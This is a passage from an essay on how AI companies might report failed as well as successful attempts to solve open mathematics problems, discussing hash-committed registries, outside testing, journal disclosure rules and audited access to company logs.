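A list of failed attempts might help competitors by showing them which problems the company considers worth trying. They could also save money by avoiding the problems on which a strong model had already failed.

Commercial secrecy already delays the publication of successful methods. In *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026), Jim Portegies, the mathematician who convened the working group behind the Leiden Declaration, complains that technology companies often keep important details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods.

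This objection gives a company some reason to delay publishing its list, but little reason to withhold it permanently. The company could reveal its unsolved problems after a year, when it would probably have a better model and its rivals would have tried many of the same problems. But the success rate would then describe an old model. To give readers a current figure, the company could immediately publish the number of problems and a separate hash for each one, then name the problems later. The hashes would let readers check that the list had not changed.

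### Private users who never report

No rule for companies would cover the thousands of people who use their own AI subscriptions to try open problems. If 10,000 users each try one problem and one in 1,000 succeeds, the public will hear about ten successes and perhaps none of the 9,990 failures.

A company could in principle search its users' conversations for open problems and count the failed attempts. But it would be hard to tell a serious attempt from idle curiosity, and many mathematicians would object to a company reading their unpublished ideas.

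Journals could collect some of the missing information more easily. The Leiden Declaration recommends a section on tools and computing resources, where authors could also state how many other problems they had tried the same system on. Some authors would forget or omit attempts, and people who never solved anything would have no paper in which to report their failures. The reported success rate would therefore be too high, but the answers would show whether a typical published success followed two failures or 200.

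### Rules that nobody can enforce

Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, admits that AI companies can ignore the group's advice, and he expects them to present whatever it says in a way that suits their public relations. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies release results if they refused to explain how to do it better. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that companies could easily have hired mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had wanted to.

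In medicine, even a legal duty to report went unenforced for years. A rule can work without a law if whoever sets it controls something researchers want. Medical journals, for example, got researchers to register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. Mathematics journals have less power over AI companies, which can publish proofs on their own websites and get worldwide attention the same day.

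Mathematicians control their own labor, and a company that releases hundreds of difficult proofs needs experts to read them, find the mistakes and explain why the results matter. The advisory group and the Harvard summit favor repositories outside the companies' control. If mathematicians came to rely on such a repository, its managers could refuse any bulk release that lacked a list of the problems attempted. This rule would affect companies only as far as they wanted mathematicians' approval, but OpenAI sought advice on its October release and adopted some of it.

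### Registries, outside tests and inside access

The easiest remedy would be an outside registry. Before starting, companies would deposit their lists of problems, or hashes of those lists, and the registry would publish the date of each deposit and later record whether the company had published the outcomes. This would expose a company that registered a list but didn't report the results. It would not detect attempts that the company never registered, including a private trial run to find out which problems the model could solve.

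A test run by outsiders prevents selective reporting, because they choose the problems and record every attempt. It is the best source for a customer who wants to compare models. With a limit of $300 per problem, the main cost of testing a model on 68 problems is modest, at about $20,000. A list of 4,000 would cost up to $1.2 million per model, and somebody would also have to choose the problems and check their formal statements. The Leiden Declaration recommends university-based and publicly funded laboratories that would be financially independent of the industry, and these could do the work.

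Outsiders can test a model only if they have access to it, and the model behind the October release was not available to the public. Companies sometimes give testers early access, as OpenAI did when Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But even a perfect outside test couldn't show how many problems the company had tried before announcing its own theorems, because it would measure only how the model performs on the testers' problems.

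To check that number, someone would have to look at the company's logs. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outsiders this kind of access for safety work. In an October 2026 update on independent evaluators, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to what Anthropic's own employees have. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with a defined scope. Both companies can remove some confidential information from what the evaluators publish.

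Neither arrangement seems to cover success rates in mathematics, but an evaluator with access to the logs of a company's attempts could check its count without reading every attempt. Suppose the company has left 3 percent of its attempts off the registered list. If the evaluator picks 100 attempts at random from the logs and checks each against the list, the chance of finding at least one omission is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. The evaluator could publish the result without naming any of the problems.

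The check would work only if the logs were complete. An employee who pastes an open problem into a chat window may leave a record that looks nothing like a run in a large experiment, so the company and the evaluator would have to agree beforehand on whether such a chat counts as an attempt. The evaluator would also need to be free to report any discrepancy, even one the company found embarrassing.

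An outside test and an audited registry measure different things, so neither replaces the other. For a release like the one in October, the audited registry would be more useful. OpenAI could have published 4,000 hashes before the first run and revealed each solved problem with its proof, while an evaluator compared a sample of the logs with the list. Outsiders would then have had a success rate that didn't depend on the company's word, and the unsolved problems could have stayed secret.
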